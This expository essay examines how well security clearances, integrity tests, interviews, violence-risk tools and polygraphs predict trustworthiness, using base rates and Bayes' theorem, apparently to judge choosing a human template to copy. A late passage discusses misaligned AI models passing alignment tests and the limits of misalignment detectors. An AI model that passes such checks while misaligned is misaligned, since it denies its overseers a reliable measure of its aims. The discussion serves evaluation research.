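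Miller looked for signs of insider wrongdoing in the appeals. At least 420 of the applicants had already committed some hostile act, most often misuse or fraud. Crime and debt were slightly less common than average in cases that involved mishandled information, security violations or misused computers, with correlations between about −0.03 and −0.06. Miller took this to suggest that more visible problems, such as crime and debt, may not be warning signs of insider threats.

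A simpler explanation is that the dataset includes only people with at least one issue. Someone included for mishandling files need not also have debts, while many of the others are included only because of their debts. This selection would produce a small negative correlation even if debt had no connection to how people handle secrets.

### Why the gap is hard to close

Serious violations are rare, and investigators miss some of them. Suppose that one cleared person in 1,000 commits a serious violation within ten years, and that investigators catch half of the offenders. A study that followed 10,000 people for ten years would record about five. Suppose also that adjudicators had noted some concern about 10% of the people they cleared, and that these people are three times as likely to offend as the rest. The study would then record an average of 1.25 offenders among them, compared with 0.5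 if the concerns did not predict offending. No statistical test could reliably detect this difference, even though a tripled risk would matter a great deal to an agency.

Baweja and colleagues suggest studying more common misconduct, such as counterproductive behavior at work. This would give researchers enough cases, but the evidence would again be Level 2.

A larger sample would not solve the problem of refused applicants, because nobody sees how they would have behaved with a clearance. Suppose an agency refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants, and 1% of the 9,600 it accepts go on to offend. The agency's records would look the same whether 10% or 1% of the refused applicants would have offended. At 10%, vetting kept out 40 offenders. At 1%, it kept out 4 and turned away 396 trustworthy people, which is no better than refusing applicants at random.

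The retailer in the earlier theft study avoided this problem by hiring everyone it tested, but no agency will do that for jobs involving nuclear secrets. The US military had the same problem when it studied moral waivers, which let people enlist despite past offenses. Fitz (1988), in *Moral Waivers as Predictors of Unsuitability Attrition in the Military*, examined whether recruits with waivers were more likely to be discharged as unsuitable. Policy kept these recruits out of sensitive jobs, so Fitz could not observe them there and called for more research. A follow-up, *Moral Waivers and Suitability for High Security Military Jobs* (1988), related waivers to clearances and to discharge for unsuitability, but such a discharge is very different from a security violation.

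Borderline approvals could provide some of the missing evidence. Miller counted 6,112 people who won a clearance on appeal, and adjudicators can also formally approve someone despite a remaining concern. If these people later had no more violations than applicants with clean files, that would suggest agencies are too strict near the cutoff, though it would reveal little about the people whom agencies refuse without hesitation.

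Because following applicants forward is so difficult, most research starts with caught spies and looks for what they had in common. This research usually lacks a comparison group. Finding that 60% of caught spies had money problems doesn't help identify spies if 60% of loyal employees had them too. Baweja and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that only a small minority of people with the supposed risk factors for insider attacks ever carry one out. Caught spies may also differ from those who are never caught.

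Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and told people that the money came from his wife's family. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and he kept his clearance after a routine reinvestigation in 1991. The FBI arrested him in 1994. Although the house looks like an obvious clue now, some honest officers also have wealthy in-laws, and an agency cannot learn how many by studying only spies.

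Ames was typical in having served for many years before he began spying. *Personnel Security* says that few people take a government job intending to spy. Two who did, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, were already foreign agents when they were hired, but the commission considered them rare exceptions. It thought standard investigations and reinvestigations were unlikely to catch spies.

We cannot know whether Ames was always disposed to sell secrets once he needed money or became so later. His first investigation missed the flaw if he always had it, but may have been accurate if his values drifted afterward. A developer choosing a template would need to worry about both missed flaws and value drift.

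### Criminal records and money troubles

The best indirect evidence concerns criminal records. ODNI reports that past crime predicts various kinds of later rule-breaking at work. The link is stronger when a person has more offenses and when the last one was more recent. The type of offense, the person's way of life and the company they keep also matter.

The link probably fades partly because a long period without offenses is itself evidence. A person who committed burglary at nineteen and has lived honestly until forty has probably passed up many chances to steal. For some problems, the link fades almost completely. The reviewers concluded that drug use in adolescence is not a risk if it stops before adulthood.

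The guidelines likewise teach adjudicators to give an old offense less weight when the applicant seems unlikely to repeat it. This assumes that people unlikely to commit another crime are also unlikely to commit a security violation. The reviewers found no direct evidence for or against this assumption. It is plausible, since both kinds of misconduct are more common among people with low self-control and low conscientiousness. It is weakest for a patient, disciplined spy, who may have neither trait.

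By this evidence, for example, Thomas Egan's several convictions would count against him and the age of the earlier ones would count in his favor. The Navy could not learn from the research how to combine the two, or how either would affect the chance that he would mishandle submarine secrets.

Criminal records are even less useful for choosing a template, because a developer would probably rule out anyone with a serious record at the start. The remaining candidates would then all look the same on this measure.

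Money troubles are more directly connected to security. ODNI reports evidence that they tend to come before security violations, white-collar crime and other misconduct at work. One explanation it offers is that debt gives people a reason to sell secrets. Another is that the traits that get people into debt, such as impulsiveness, may also make them careless or dishonest. Either explanation gives an employer reason to worry, but a copy of a person's mind would keep the traits and not necessarily the debt. Evidence that debt predicts misconduct is therefore of limited help in choosing whom to copy unless researchers can separate the effect of the debt from the effect of the traits.

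### The quality of clearance data

A study linking investigations to later conduct would need good records, but the government has trouble with much simpler statistics. ODNI requires agencies to report figures such as how many investigations they complete and how long these take. GAO checked 305 of these statistics, covering seven agencies and one quarter of fiscal year 2024, and found that 39% were inaccurate and another 24% were incomplete. Of the figures on timeliness, 86% were inaccurate, and a third were off by 20% or more. The main reason was a calculation method that did not follow ODNI's guidance. As a result, much of the data that Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

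GAO mostly checked whether the reported statistics matched the agencies' own case data, so its auditors had no way to notice errors in the case data. GAO had added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs in 2018, partly because there were no measures of the quality of investigations.

In 2026 the Performance Accountability Council began to count all investigations when reporting how long they take, instead of only the fastest 90%. For new investigations for high-risk jobs, this raised the average for April to June from 67 days to 82. The new figure is more accurate, but it still measures only speed, not whether agencies cleared the right people.

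### Continuous vetting

For decades, agencies reinvestigated cleared employees every few years, and at least every five years for a Top Secret clearance. Continuous vetting replaces this with ongoing checks that send an alert when something new turns up. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

The case for the change is strong. An initial investigation has to predict a person's conduct over a whole career, and nobody has shown that it can. With continuous vetting, the agency only needs to notice that something has changed and respond in time. With checks every five years, an arrest or a bankruptcy would go unexamined for two and a half years on average, unless someone reported it. Continuous vetting could cut that to days or weeks. Baweja and colleagues also argue that testing people only when they apply is not enough, because a person's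 risk changes over time.

In 1997 the Moynihan commission proposed scanning databases for criminal, credit, travel and business records. It expected this to be cheaper and more accurate than sending investigators out again.

The share of the workforce under continuous vetting rose from 72% in the summer of 2025 to 78% in the spring of 2026, and the government plans to cover everyone by September 2028. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor," mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Someone also has to look into each alert, which is partly why DCSA's caseload grew from 101,000 to 121,000 investigations in a single quarter.

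Evidence that continuous vetting prevents harm is also hard to find. Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford began the research for *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services* around 1990 because so little was known about whether such programs worked. The council's 2026 report still measures success by how many people are enrolled and does not count the violations that alerts have helped to prevent or detect.

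Continuous vetting can only respond to what gets into a record. It may catch an employee who falls into debt or gets arrested for drunk driving. But an employee with no money problems who copies secret files because of their beliefs might never trigger an alert, or might trigger one only after the theft. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* describes attacks by spies such as Robert Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to Moscow, as rare but typically among the most damaging.

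Continuous vetting therefore works best against people who go wrong gradually and leave traces while there is still time to revoke their access. It probably also deters some misconduct, since employees know the checks are running. Deterrence helps the agency, but it makes a clean record weaker evidence of a good disposition.

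## Interviews, psychological evaluations and structured risk ratings

Employers, police departments and courts often want someone to meet a candidate in person because an interviewer or psychologist, unlike a questionnaire, can follow up on an evasive answer. Assessors who follow fixed rules usually predict behavior better than those who rely on their impressions, but even the best methods are often wrong about individuals.

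### What makes an assessment structured

In an unstructured interview, a manager chats with each applicant and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, such as "Tell me about a time when you noticed a mistake in your favor." The interviewer scores each answer on an anchored scale, which has a written description for each score. A 1 might mean the applicant kept quiet about the mistake, a 3 that she admitted it when someone asked, and a 5 that she reported it straight away. The interviewer then combines the scores using a rule set in advance, such as adding them up.

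Without such rules, two interviewers may draw opposite conclusions from the same answer, and the same interviewer may judge more harshly when tired. These inconsistencies add noise to the scores, which makes them less predictive. An interviewer who likes someone may also ask that person easier questions or give too much weight to one vivid detail.

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use structured ratings to judge whether someone will be violent or offend again. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) describe two types in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*. Actuarial tools use a formula to estimate the probability of violence within a certain period. In structured professional judgment, the assessor checks a fixed list of risk factors, then uses their own judgment to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. Security clearances resemble the second type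 because adjudicators apply the same 13 guidelines to everyone but have no formula for reaching a decision.

Until recently, the evidence that structured risk tools are more accurate than unstructured judgments was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that no existing systematic review had directly compared the two. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for an assessor's judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then pooled 31 studies that made the direct comparison, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools were more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, and they remained so after the researchers adjusted for study quality.

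*Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of 118 studies of sexual offenders in which actuarial scores tended to become less accurate when assessors adjusted them. In that research, structured professional judgment was more accurate than free judgment but less accurate than actuarial tools. Fazel and colleagues, however, found that actuarial tools did no better than structured judgment. Most of the benefit over free judgment may therefore come from making assessors consider the same relevant facts every time, and it is less clear that an actuarial formula adds much.

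### Interviews and other hiring methods

For years, the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that many of these correlations were 0.10 to 0.20 too high.

The problem was that earlier meta-analyses took the correction for range restriction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of current employees as well. A large correction can make sense when researchers test applicants and then follow the ones who get the job. But about 80% of studies test current employees, who were usually hired on some other basis, so their scores on the new test vary almost as much as applicants' scores would.

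Critics replied that range restriction can also matter among current employees. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, 2023) agreed, but only for cases where the employer hired very selectively and used a method that correlates strongly (above 0.70) with the new test. They thought it implausible that most studies met these conditions, which seems right.

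The table compares the old and new estimates. The standard deviation measures how much validity varies across settings, and about nine in ten settings should have a validity above the low end.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised mean | Standard deviation | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
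| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, more than twice that of unstructured ones. But their validity varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, perhaps because some employers design their interviews carefully and others take shortcuts. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer a biographical questionnaire, which has slightly lower validity on average but higher validity at the low end of its range. A developer choosing a template has even more reason to consider the low end, since the developer chooses only once, in a setting that nobody has studied.

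All these coefficients are for overall job performance, and studies often leave it unclear whether the people who rated performance considered theft or rule-breaking. The figure of 0.42 is therefore weak evidence about whether an interview can detect dishonesty. An embezzler with charm might interview well and get excellent ratings from his supervisor until someone checks the accounts, and a validation study would count those ratings as evidence that the interview worked.

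Combining methods improves the prediction of job performance. When Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, including interviews, integrity tests and biographical questionnaires, the expected validity rose to 0.61. The integrity test had the second-largest weight, after the interview, so it seems to measure something that the other methods don't. But even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in job performance unexplained.

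Most of the best hiring methods sample the work, either by having applicants do part of the job or by asking how they handled similar tasks. A person who might become a template cannot provide such a sample, because nobody has ever run as a million copies.

### Psychological screening of police

Police misconduct is closer to what a developer should worry about than a clerk's poor performance is, because officers have power over other people and often work without a supervisor nearby. Many departments give candidates psychological tests before hiring them. *Compatibility Assessment and Prediction of Misconduct* (Schneider, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), whose second edition has 567 true-or-false items and takes one to two hours. Its scales for aggression, impulsivity and neuroticism have predicted police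 misconduct, including excessive force and abuse of authority.

The MMPI also has scales meant to detect dishonest answers. Schneider and colleagues cite several studies in which these scales detected malingering (pretending to be ill). In one, people with callous and aggressive traits were worse than others at avoiding detection. This is encouraging, but police applicants have the opposite motive, to seem healthier than they are.

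*Prediction of Serious Misconduct in Law Enforcement Officers* (Twibell, McGrath and Guller, 2022) compared 143 officers who had a history of serious misconduct with 429 matched officers. All had taken the Candidate and Officer Personnel Survey–Revised, a test made for public safety jobs, and most had also taken the Personality Assessment Inventory, a general personality test. The groups differed slightly on seven scales of the public safety test and one index of the personality test. Twibell and colleagues concluded that some of these scales, at certain cutoff scores, could help predict serious misconduct.

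A police chief cannot use the study alone to estimate how likely a particular candidate is to commit misconduct. A quarter of the officers in it were offenders because the researchers picked three comparison officers for each offender. Suppose a scale flags 30% of officers who commit serious misconduct and 15% of the rest. In a sample like this one, it would flag 43 offenders and 64 others, so 40% of the flagged officers would be offenders. In a police force of 10,000 where 2% commit serious misconduct, it would flag 60 offenders and 1,470 others, so only about 4% of the flagged officers would be offenders. If 0.5% of the force committed serious misconduct, that share would fall to about 1%. The study's results would be the same at either rate, so estimating an individual's risk requires a base rate from another source.

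Comparisons between flagged and unflagged officers also change. Flagged officers would be 1.9 times as likely as unflagged ones to be offenders in the sample, but 2.4 times as likely in the force with a 2% rate. For reasons like these, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) excluded studies of this design unless the researchers had drawn both groups from a larger group that they followed over time.

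Twibell and colleagues also studied only people who had become officers, so their data exclude rejected candidates, as does research on security clearances.

### What the Defense Department's researchers concluded

Schneider and colleagues wrote their review for the Defense Department's personnel security research center. In 2019, after a report on sexual assault in the military, the Secretary of Defense had called for better ways to identify recruits with strong moral character. The researchers searched the literature for predictors of misconduct, violence or early departure from the military, and found 17. Five were biographical (alcohol use, tobacco use, past misconduct, education and psychiatric history). Nine were traits that raise the risk, such as dishonesty, impulsivity and hostility. The other three (grit, hardiness and resilience) lower it.

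The researchers concluded that past misconduct is the best-established predictor, but that adding other predictors improves accuracy. They also found that tests of several traits work better than tests of one, and recommended that any screening test include checks for careless or dishonest answers. No existing test covers all 17 predictors, though they thought it possible to build one.

This is sensible advice for an organization that recruits large numbers of people. It is less useful for choosing one exceptionally trustworthy person, partly because many of the studies measured something other than betrayal of trust. In one study, 18% of Air Force recruits without a high school diploma were discharged from basic training, compared with 3% of those with one. Much of the evidence for grit is also about who finishes demanding training, and a determined person might still steal.

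The review also treats some of the evidence on integrity tests too favorably. It describes a home improvement chain where dismissals for theft, violence and drug use fell by 50% after it began hiring only people who passed such a test. But something else may have changed at the same time, as in the other company-wide studies of these tests.

In one experiment in the review, researchers gave people a chance to cheat and measured three traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a willingness to use any means to gain power. All three predicted cheating, but only psychopathy did when people thought they were likely to get caught. Some people with the other two traits may therefore behave well under supervision and cheat when they feel safe. But Schneider and colleagues warn that a common short test of these traits should be interpreted cautiously when a job is at stake, particularly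 its Machiavellianism scale, because manipulative people may adjust their answers.

A developer could assess candidates more thoroughly than a military recruiter can. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires a trained clinician to interview the person and examine outside records, so the review describes it as practical only for small groups. In a study that followed 300 convicted men, 35% of those who scored high on psychopathy committed another violent offense, compared with 5% of those who were not psychopaths. But an estimated 15% to 25% of people in prison have psychopathic traits, compared with about 1% of the general population. A low score would therefore be reassuring about a convicted man but much less informative about an ordinary candidate, who would probably have scored low anyway.

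### How well risk tools predict violence

Violence-risk tools are easier to study than security clearances because violence is common enough among the people assessed that researchers can follow them and count the cases. Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples covering almost 25,000 people in 13 countries. About 24% of them offended over an average of roughly four years.

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick at random one person who later became violent and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the tool gave the violent person the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The median for the violence tools was 0.72, so a tool with the median AUC would rank about 28% of such pairs in the wrong order.

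Fazel and colleagues also found that 41% of people whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The figures varied a lot between samples. In the middle half of samples, the share of the higher-risk group that committed violence ranged from 27% to 60%. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, by Singh, Fazel and colleagues, also describes these rates as uncertain and often missing from studies.

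Later research has found similar accuracy. Ogonah and colleagues examined 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending, the average AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The highest figure came from a short version of the HCR-20, a widely used checklist, that includes only the ten items about a person's history. The full checklist did about as well, with an AUC of 0.69, so the assessor's view of the person's current state and future plans seems to have added little. This agrees with the Defense Department review's emphasis on past behavior.

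The newest meta-analysis covers the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide-Revised (VRAG-R), an actuarial tool released in 2013. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies with 3,932 participants and found an AUC of 0.72 for violent reoffending, the same as the average for the tool's predecessor. The AUC for sexual reoffending was only 0.65. The tool did not predict violence inside hospitals in either of the two studies that examined it, so a tool that works reasonably well in one setting can fail in another.

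Almost all of this evidence has serious weaknesses. Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of their 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, and Au and colleagues said the same of all 15 of theirs. Few studies checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. A tool that reported double everyone's true risk would rank people in the same order as one that reported the true risks, so it would have the same AUC, but a judge who relied on its percentages might keep people in prison for too long.

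This could easily happen when a tool moves to a new population. In the group used to develop the original Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, 31% of people committed another violent offense. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) found recent reconviction rates for violence of 13% in Austria and 21% in Germany. The two countries' figures cover different kinds of offenders over different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the tool's original percentages would probably be too high for both.

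The tools may also be more accurate than they appear. If a hospital watches a high-risk patient closely and prevents an attack, the rating will be recorded as a false alarm. It is uncertain whether using the tools prevents violence. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a 2024 review, describes an analysis of 12 studies of this question, of which seven found no effect, four found less violence or offending, and one had mixed results.

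### Whether the tools can identify safe people

Fazel and colleagues found the results for the low-risk group somewhat encouraging and suggested using the tools to identify people who are unlikely to offend. This would suit a developer, who needs only one safe mind and can reject many others. But the 91% figure has to be compared with the share of all participants who did not become violent, because most people in these studies did not.

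In the violence samples, the median base rate was 32%. The typical tool rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, along with 64% of those who did not. Applied to 1,000 people, these rates give the following result:

| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Rated low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

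Overall, 32% of these people became violent, compared with just under 10% of those the tool rated low risk. This is a real improvement, but the tool achieved it by rating nearly three-quarters of the people as moderate or high risk, including most of those who did not become violent.

Where reoffending is rare, the share of people rated low risk who do not reoffend is even higher, but less of that is due to the tool. Weber and colleagues pooled the error rates of four common tools and calculated how each would perform at low and high base rates taken from recent statistics. The table adds the share of all offenders who would not reoffend, which is how often someone would be right by rating everybody low risk.

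| Tool and type of offense | Base rate | High-risk people who reoffend | All people who do not reoffend | Low-risk people who do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, sexual | 2% | 6% | 98% | 98.7% |
| Static-99R, sexual | 13% | 33% | 87% | 91.5% |
| VRAG, violent | 13% | 23% | 87% | 92.4% |
| VRAG, violent | 21% | 35% | 79% | 87.3% |
| ODARA, against a partner | 13% | 24% | 87% | 93.3% |
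| ODARA, against a partner | 46% | 64% | 54% | 79.4% |
| LSI-R, any | 27% | 36% | 73% | 81.0% |
| LSI-R, any | 53% | 63% | 47% | 58.3% |

The highest number in the last column, 98.7%, is barely better than the 98% one would get without a tool. In that row, a low rating reduces a person's estimated risk from 2% to 1.3%. The ODARA's figure is only 79.4%, but a low rating on it reduces the estimated risk far more, from 46% to about 21%. Across the eight rows, the reduction ranges from a fifth to slightly more than half.

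Even these figures may flatter the tools, because official records, like employers' theft records, miss undetected offenses.

A low rating is good evidence that someone is safer than the average person in the group studied, but the high percentages come largely from the group's base rate. These groups were mostly convicted offenders and psychiatric patients. For choosing a template, the tools have the same drawback as criminal records. They depend heavily on a history of violence or crime, so nearly all of a developer's candidates would probably get the lowest rating.

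## How much risk remains in a candidate who passes

The risk that remains in a candidate who passes depends on both the group and the test. Bayes' theorem separates how much each contributes.

### Bayes' theorem

The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose work on it came out in 1764, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in this form, where H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence:

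P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

In the earlier table of 1,000 invented applicants, 5% would misuse the position. Of those, 40% passed, and 78% of all applicants passed. The residual risk, meaning the chance that an applicant who passed would misuse the position, is therefore 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.78, or 2.6%, as before.

A second form of the theorem uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

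odds after passing = odds before × (share of bad candidates who pass ÷ share of good candidates who pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, so passing halves the odds that the applicant is unsafe, from 1 to 19 to 1 to 38. The likelihood ratio depends on the test, while the odds before testing depend on the group, so we can examine them separately.

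Passing a test reduces the odds that a candidate is bad by a factor of at most one divided by the test's miss rate, because no more than 100% of good candidates can pass. A test that catches 60% of bad candidates misses 40%, so passing it reduces the odds by a factor of 2.5 at most. For a test that catches 99%, the limit is 100. *calibrating alignment evals*, a post about tests of AI models, likewise argues that a reported pass rate of 97% means something very different on these two tests.

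### The polygraph example

A polygraph records physical responses, such as breathing and blood flow, while an examiner asks questions. After the US Energy Department asked for a review of its use on laboratory staff, a committee of scientists worked through an example in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the committee thought polygraphs could achieve in practice. If the examiners set the cutoff to catch 80% of the spies, the results are:

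| | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Passed | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Most discussion of this example is about the people who failed. About 200 innocent employees fail for every spy who does, so someone who fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

Someone choosing a template cares about the 8,394 people who passed, two of whom (about 1 in 4,200) are spies. Before the test, a candidate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, so passing reduced the risk only about fourfold.

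The committee also applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 5,200 who passed, 1,000 (19%) were guilty. Passing reduces the odds of guilt by a factor of about four in both groups, but a 19% chance of guilt is still too high to trust a suspect with state secrets.

The Pentagon was still using polygraphs in 2026, when it tested some of the highest-ranking US military officials while looking for the source of leaks, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reported that roughly 50 people were tested on the staff that serves the military's top commanders. Suppose exactly one of those 50 was a source and the test was as accurate as the one in the committee's example. A person who failed would then have about a 1 in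 11 chance of being the source, and a person who passed about 1 in 200.

Real screening programs have often been more lenient than the example. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report on 8,784 polygraph tests in which only 3% of people reacted significantly or gave substantive information. The committee concluded that most serious offenders would pass with such a lenient cutoff. In its example, a cutoff that catches half of the spies leaves 5 among the 9,655 people who pass, so passing does not quite halve the risk that someone is a spy. A cutoff that catches a fifth of the spies reduces that risk by only about 20%.

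The committee nevertheless found that many security officials believed passing a polygraph clears someone of suspicion. It thought that if the FBI agent Robert Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, he would most likely never have been caught. It also knew of no study that compared applicants' polygraph scores with their later security violations, a gap that also exists for background investigations.

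*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed research done since the 2003 report on the main type of polygraph test and found that the quality of that research had hardly improved. It concluded that the report's main conclusions still stood, and that defenders of the test, who claim an accuracy of 90% or more, had misread the report.

### Why a template can face a stricter test

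In the polygraph example, the laboratory could catch more spies by setting a stricter cutoff for suspicious responses, but it would have to investigate or dismiss even more of its own scientists. The National Research Council therefore argues that the right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A strict cutoff makes more sense for applicants than for existing employees, and more sense for baggage screeners than for nuclear physicists, who are harder to replace.

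Someone choosing a single template from a large pool is in an even better position, because they can reject thousands of trustworthy candidates and lose little beyond the effort of testing them. But accepting an untrustworthy one could do far more harm than a bad hire.

Decision theory turns this into a rule. An appendix to the National Research Council report gives the general version, which for two groups amounts to rejecting a candidate whenever

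(probability of the evidence if bad ÷ probability if good) > (odds of being good × cost of rejecting a good candidate ÷ cost of accepting a bad one)

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is bad. If accepting a bad candidate does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the right-hand side is about 1, and the employer should reject anyone whose results a bad candidate would be more likely to produce than a good one. If it does a million times as much harm, the right-hand side is about 0.001, and the employer should accept only candidates whose results a good candidate would be at least 1,000 times as likely to produce as a bad one.

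The committee's own model can show what a stricter cutoff would achieve. It treats the scores of spies and of innocent people as two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Moving the cutoff gives roughly these results for a test with an AUC of 0.90:

| Spies caught | Innocent people who pass | Risk in a person who passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 99% | 30% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

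A laboratory could hardly fail 90% of its staff, but someone looking for one template would still have about 1,000 people to choose from. A strict cutoff helps less when the test is weaker. With an AUC of 0.70, close to that of the violence-risk tools, a cutoff that catches 99% of spies passes only 6% of innocent people, and about 1 in 5,600 of those who pass is still a spy.

The committee warned against taking this model's numbers literally. That warning applies most to the bottom row of the table, which depends on how the one spy in a thousand with the most innocent-looking responses would score.

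### A candidate from the top 1 in 1,000

Integrity tests give a graded score, so a developer could pick someone from the very top rather than anyone who passes. To estimate the remaining risk, suppose that people's propensity to misuse trust follows a bell curve and that the top 1%, those more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, would actually do it. Suppose also that test scores follow a bell curve, with higher scores for people who seem more trustworthy, and that the chosen candidate scores 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, which is the average for the top 1 in 1,000.

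Let r be the strength of the correlation between score and propensity. The candidate's expected propensity is then r × 3.37 standard deviations below average. The actual propensity could be higher or lower, and its spread around the expected value is √(1 − r²). The distance from the expected value up to the cutoff, measured in units of that spread, is

d = (2.326 + r × 3.37) ÷ √(1 − r²)

The residual risk is the share of a bell curve that lies more than d standard deviations above its mean.

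With r = 0.15, the 2012 estimate for misconduct in employee records, d is 2.832 ÷ 0.989, or 2.86, and the residual risk is about 1 in 480. With r = 0.40, close to the 1993 estimate for overt tests of applicants, d is 4.01 and the risk is about 1 in 33,000. The disagreement between the two research teams changes the risk by a factor of about 70, though it might make only a modest difference to a retailer's losses.

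Passing the weaker test lowers the risk only about fivefold, from the base rate of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500. A candidate who passes has outscored more than 99.9% of people but is expected to be only half a standard deviation more trustworthy than average.

The base rate matters a great deal too. The table includes r = 0.25, the middle of the range that Sackett considers typical.

| Base rate | r = 0.15 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.40 |
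|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 67 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Nobody knows which row to use because, as the National Research Council observed, base rates in screening are never really known and can only be bounded roughly. The Council put major spies at far below 1% of security agency staff, since the FBI had caught one among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. But it thought many more people disclose secrets in smaller ways, such as by talking to a spouse. The base rate therefore depends on which misuse of trust one is worried about.

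The base rate of misalignment could be much higher for AI models. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning they have the aims the developer intended. If a test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the rest, a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being aligned. If 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, passing would raise a model's chance of being aligned from 1% to about 2%.

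### Converting the published correlations

The formula needs the correlation between the score and a person's underlying propensity. Many studies instead report the correlation between the score and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the employer caught the person stealing. When the outcome is rare, this correlation is much smaller, even if the test is just as good, because a graded score cannot closely match an outcome that is "no" for almost everyone.

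The standard conversion multiplies the reported correlation by √(p(1 − p)) ÷ h, where p is the base rate and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. At a base rate of 1%, this is 0.0995 ÷ 0.0267, or 3.7. A study with a yes-or-no outcome would therefore report the example's correlation of 0.40 as 0.11, and its correlation of 0.15 as 0.04.

A real retailer hired all 3,790 people it tested. The correlation between passing the test and getting caught was only 0.08, partly because both were yes-or-no measures. If the test score and the underlying propensity both follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.29 between them would produce the retailer's results. With that correlation and a base rate of 1%, the top candidate's residual risk is about 1 in 3,600, much lower than 1 in 480.

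The low published figures for theft may therefore make the tests look worse than they are. But readers have to check what each study measured and whether its figures have already been converted. Some criteria, such as the number of days absent, are already graded and need little or no conversion. Some researchers also convert their results before publishing them, and converting those results again would make a mediocre test look excellent.

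### How little is known about the highest scorers

A correlation summarizes a whole group, most of whom score near the middle. In a study of 3,790 people, about four are in the top 1 in 1,000. Researchers will almost certainly find no offenders among those four, whether their risk is 1 in 480 or 1 in 33,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 33,000, researchers would have to follow about 100,000 top scorers and find no offenders. They would need to test about 100 million people to find that many top scorers.

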